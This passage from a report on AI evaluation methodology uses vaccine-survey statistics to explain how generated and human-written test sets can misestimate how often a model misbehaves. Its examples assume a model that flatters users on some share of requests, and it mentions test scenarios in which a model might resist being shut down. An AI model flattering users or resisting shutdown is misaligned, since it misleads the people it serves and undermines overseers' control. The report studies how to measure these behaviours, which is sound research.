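The vaccine surveys described earlier show the effect of a population gap in real data. According to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, the largest survey recruited respondents through Facebook and adjusted results for age and gender, but not for education or race. People without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine, remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. In May 2021, that survey's estimate was off by 17 percentage points,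 while the estimate from a panel of about 1,000 people recruited by post from a list of addresses was off by 4.2.

Meng gives an exact formula for this kind of error:

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation between giving a particular answer and being in the sample. In the earlier example of 2.3 million voters, f was 1%, σ was about 0.5 and ρ was about −0.005. These values give an error of about 2.5 percentage points, which equals the standard error of a random sample of 400.

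Generated items aren't a fixed share of a real population, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. But they share a limitation that Meng describes for ρ, which can't be estimated from the sample alone because the sample includes no one who stayed out of it. Likewise, a set of generated items, however large, contains no information about how the model behaves on other items. Meng suggests learning about ρ from earlier elections, much as Tan and Zrnic learn about the gap from earlier tests.

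The surveys also show that an estimate of the gap can go out of date. The largest survey was only a few points off in January 2021, and correcting its May figure by the January error would have left most of the bias in place. A gap measured on one model may be equally misleading for its successor.

Reweighting can remove the part of a gap that comes from the mix of items. Suppose the model flatters on half of all requests for feedback and on 12.5% of other requests. If feedback requests make up 20% of the target population but 36% of the generated items, the model flatters on 20% of the target population and 26% of the generated items. Weighting each topic by its share of the target population removes the whole gap. But this works only if the model behaves the same way on generated and real requests within each topic. In the vaccine survey, the underrepresentation of some education and racial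 groups explained only part of the error.

A biased sample can estimate differences more reliably than levels. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, studied the Indian version of the Facebook survey, which overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 percentage points on average. Its 25,000 weekly responses were about as informative as two random ones. The survey estimated changes over time better, and the American version did better on both changes over time and the difference between women and men, because part of the bias cancelled. A generated test may likewise detect a change between two versions of a model better than it measures the rate for either. But the bias doesn't always cancel. In March 2021, the American survey's ranking of the states by vaccine uptake barely agreed with the official one.

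### When the human-written set is the unrepresentative one

Human-written test items often aren't a random sample of the target population, although this report has so far treated the clean items as one. In the study by van Elburg and colleagues, human questions differed greatly between collections. Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD questions that people could answer with a few words copied from the text, while the ASQA questions were ambiguous by design. The two company collections were closer to real use because they contained questions, often general or vague, that employees had asked a chatbot, but an expert had removed those that seemed irrelevant or not sensible.

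If the researcher wants the rate in real use, a human-written test set can give a less accurate estimate than a generated one. Suppose the model flatters in 20% of real requests, 12% of human-written items and 26% of generated ones. However many human-written items the researcher uses, the estimate will be no more accurate than one from 25 real requests (0.16/0.08²). For generated items, the limit is 44 real requests (0.16/0.06²). Adjusting the generated rate to match the human-written one would increase its error from 6 to 8 percentage points.

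Careful sampling does not always prevent this either. Yang and colleagues found that a small Indian telephone survey, designed to represent the population, still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 percentage points on average. Its 2,700 responses gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of nine people would have.

Generated items can also cover situations that the human writers left out, which is one reason the researchers who rewrote Anthropic's risk questions didn't restrict their versions to the human-written topics. But generated items don't always have broader coverage. The rewritten questions were on average about 3% more varied than the original generated ones by one measure of diversity and 1% less varied by another. Majurski and Matuszek found that most of their models wrote questions about as varied as the human ones, but GPT-4.1, one of the more capable models, wrote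 less varied ones.

Some behaviours can't be sampled from real use. Few users have ever created a situation in which a model might resist being shut down, for example, so neither human-written nor generated items can be a random sample of real cases. The researcher then has to define the population, perhaps as a list of scenarios with a stated weight for each, and the behaviour rate depends on those weights. People and models can both write items to that specification, and the population gap then depends on how well each set follows it.
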